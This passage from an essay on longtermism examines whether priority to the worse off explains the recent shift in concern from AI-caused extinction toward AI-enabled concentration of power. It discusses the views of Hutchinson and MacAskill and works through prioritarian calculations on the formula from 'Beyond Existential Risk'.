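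Hutchinson points out that pausing AI development would allow more time to prepare for both extinction and tyranny, and that protecting whistleblowers would help reveal either danger. Someone deciding whether to support a pause therefore doesn't need to know how a prioritarian ranks the two.

Priority to the worse off matters when choosing between projects that help different people. It could shift money from reducing the risk of extinction toward food reserves, or from making good futures better toward preventing torture. It could also affect alignment research, such as how much effort goes into making failures less cruel. For a donor deciding only whether to fund work to prevent AI takeovers, the size of the risk and the quality of the work will usually matter much more.

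### The recent shift away from extinction

Longtermists have started to pay more attention to AI catastrophes that leave people alive. Hutchinson wrote in May 2026 that a decade earlier they mostly worried about events that would kill everyone. Many now rank extreme concentrations of power among their top concerns. MacAskill reports a survey from a February meeting on existential security in which AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they may not have been typical.

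Hutchinson gives three main reasons for the shift:

- Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, since current systems understand human requests fairly well.
- AI has progressed quickly enough that governments struggle to respond, but slowly enough that ambitious people have time to plan how to control it.
- The US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and more hostile to AI safety laws.

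Priority to the worse off is not one of them. Hutchinson also suspects that some of the causes are social. For example, conflicts at OpenAI made power-seeking at AI companies more visible, and more people can agree to oppose tyranny than to worry about extinction.

Rendall comes closest to a prioritarian explanation. He suggested in the comments that longtermists may have become more concerned about suffering. Someone who cares more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness will worry less about extinction and more about dystopia. Hutchinson doubts that this explains much, because longtermists discussed such risks before 2015 and the main arguments for them concern misaligned AI more than human rulers. Rendall's suggestion also isn't quite the priority view, because prioritarians give extra weight to raising someone from +4 to +25, even though that person's life is already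 worth living.

MacAskill's own explanation concerns who controls the future. He thinks humanity survives in most cases where AI disempowers it, and that AI spreads to other stars in nearly all of them. AI safety would then affect who guides a very large civilization but have little effect on whether one exists. This could be true even if everyone in that civilization lived well, so the explanation gives no special weight to the badly off.

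*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, makes a more formal case. It argues against a rule proposed by Nick Bostrom, which tells people who want to do the most good to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 1 marks their values with the action, and 0 marks their values without it. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures where we avoid it. Bostrom's rule works only if the second part is always small, which would be true if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible.

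*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that picture, mainly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, which would allow many futures of middling value. It illustrates the danger of Bostrom's rule with a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but makes future civilization 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. The first part of the formula is a gain of 1% and the second a loss of 5%. Under Bostrom's rule, we should choose the world government anyway. The paper concludes that we should also try to delay or improve decisions that could become permanent, such as who governs advanced AI and how countries divide space.

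The reasons here also don't include priority to the worse off. A prioritarian can accept the formula but would want to know who bears the 5% loss. Suppose everyone would otherwise have a well-being of 100. If the world government lowers everyone to 95, the prioritarian loss is 1.6%, slightly more than the 1% gain from preventing extinction. If it instead leaves one person in 40 at −100 and everyone else at 100, total well-being falls by the same 5%, but the prioritarian loss is 21%.
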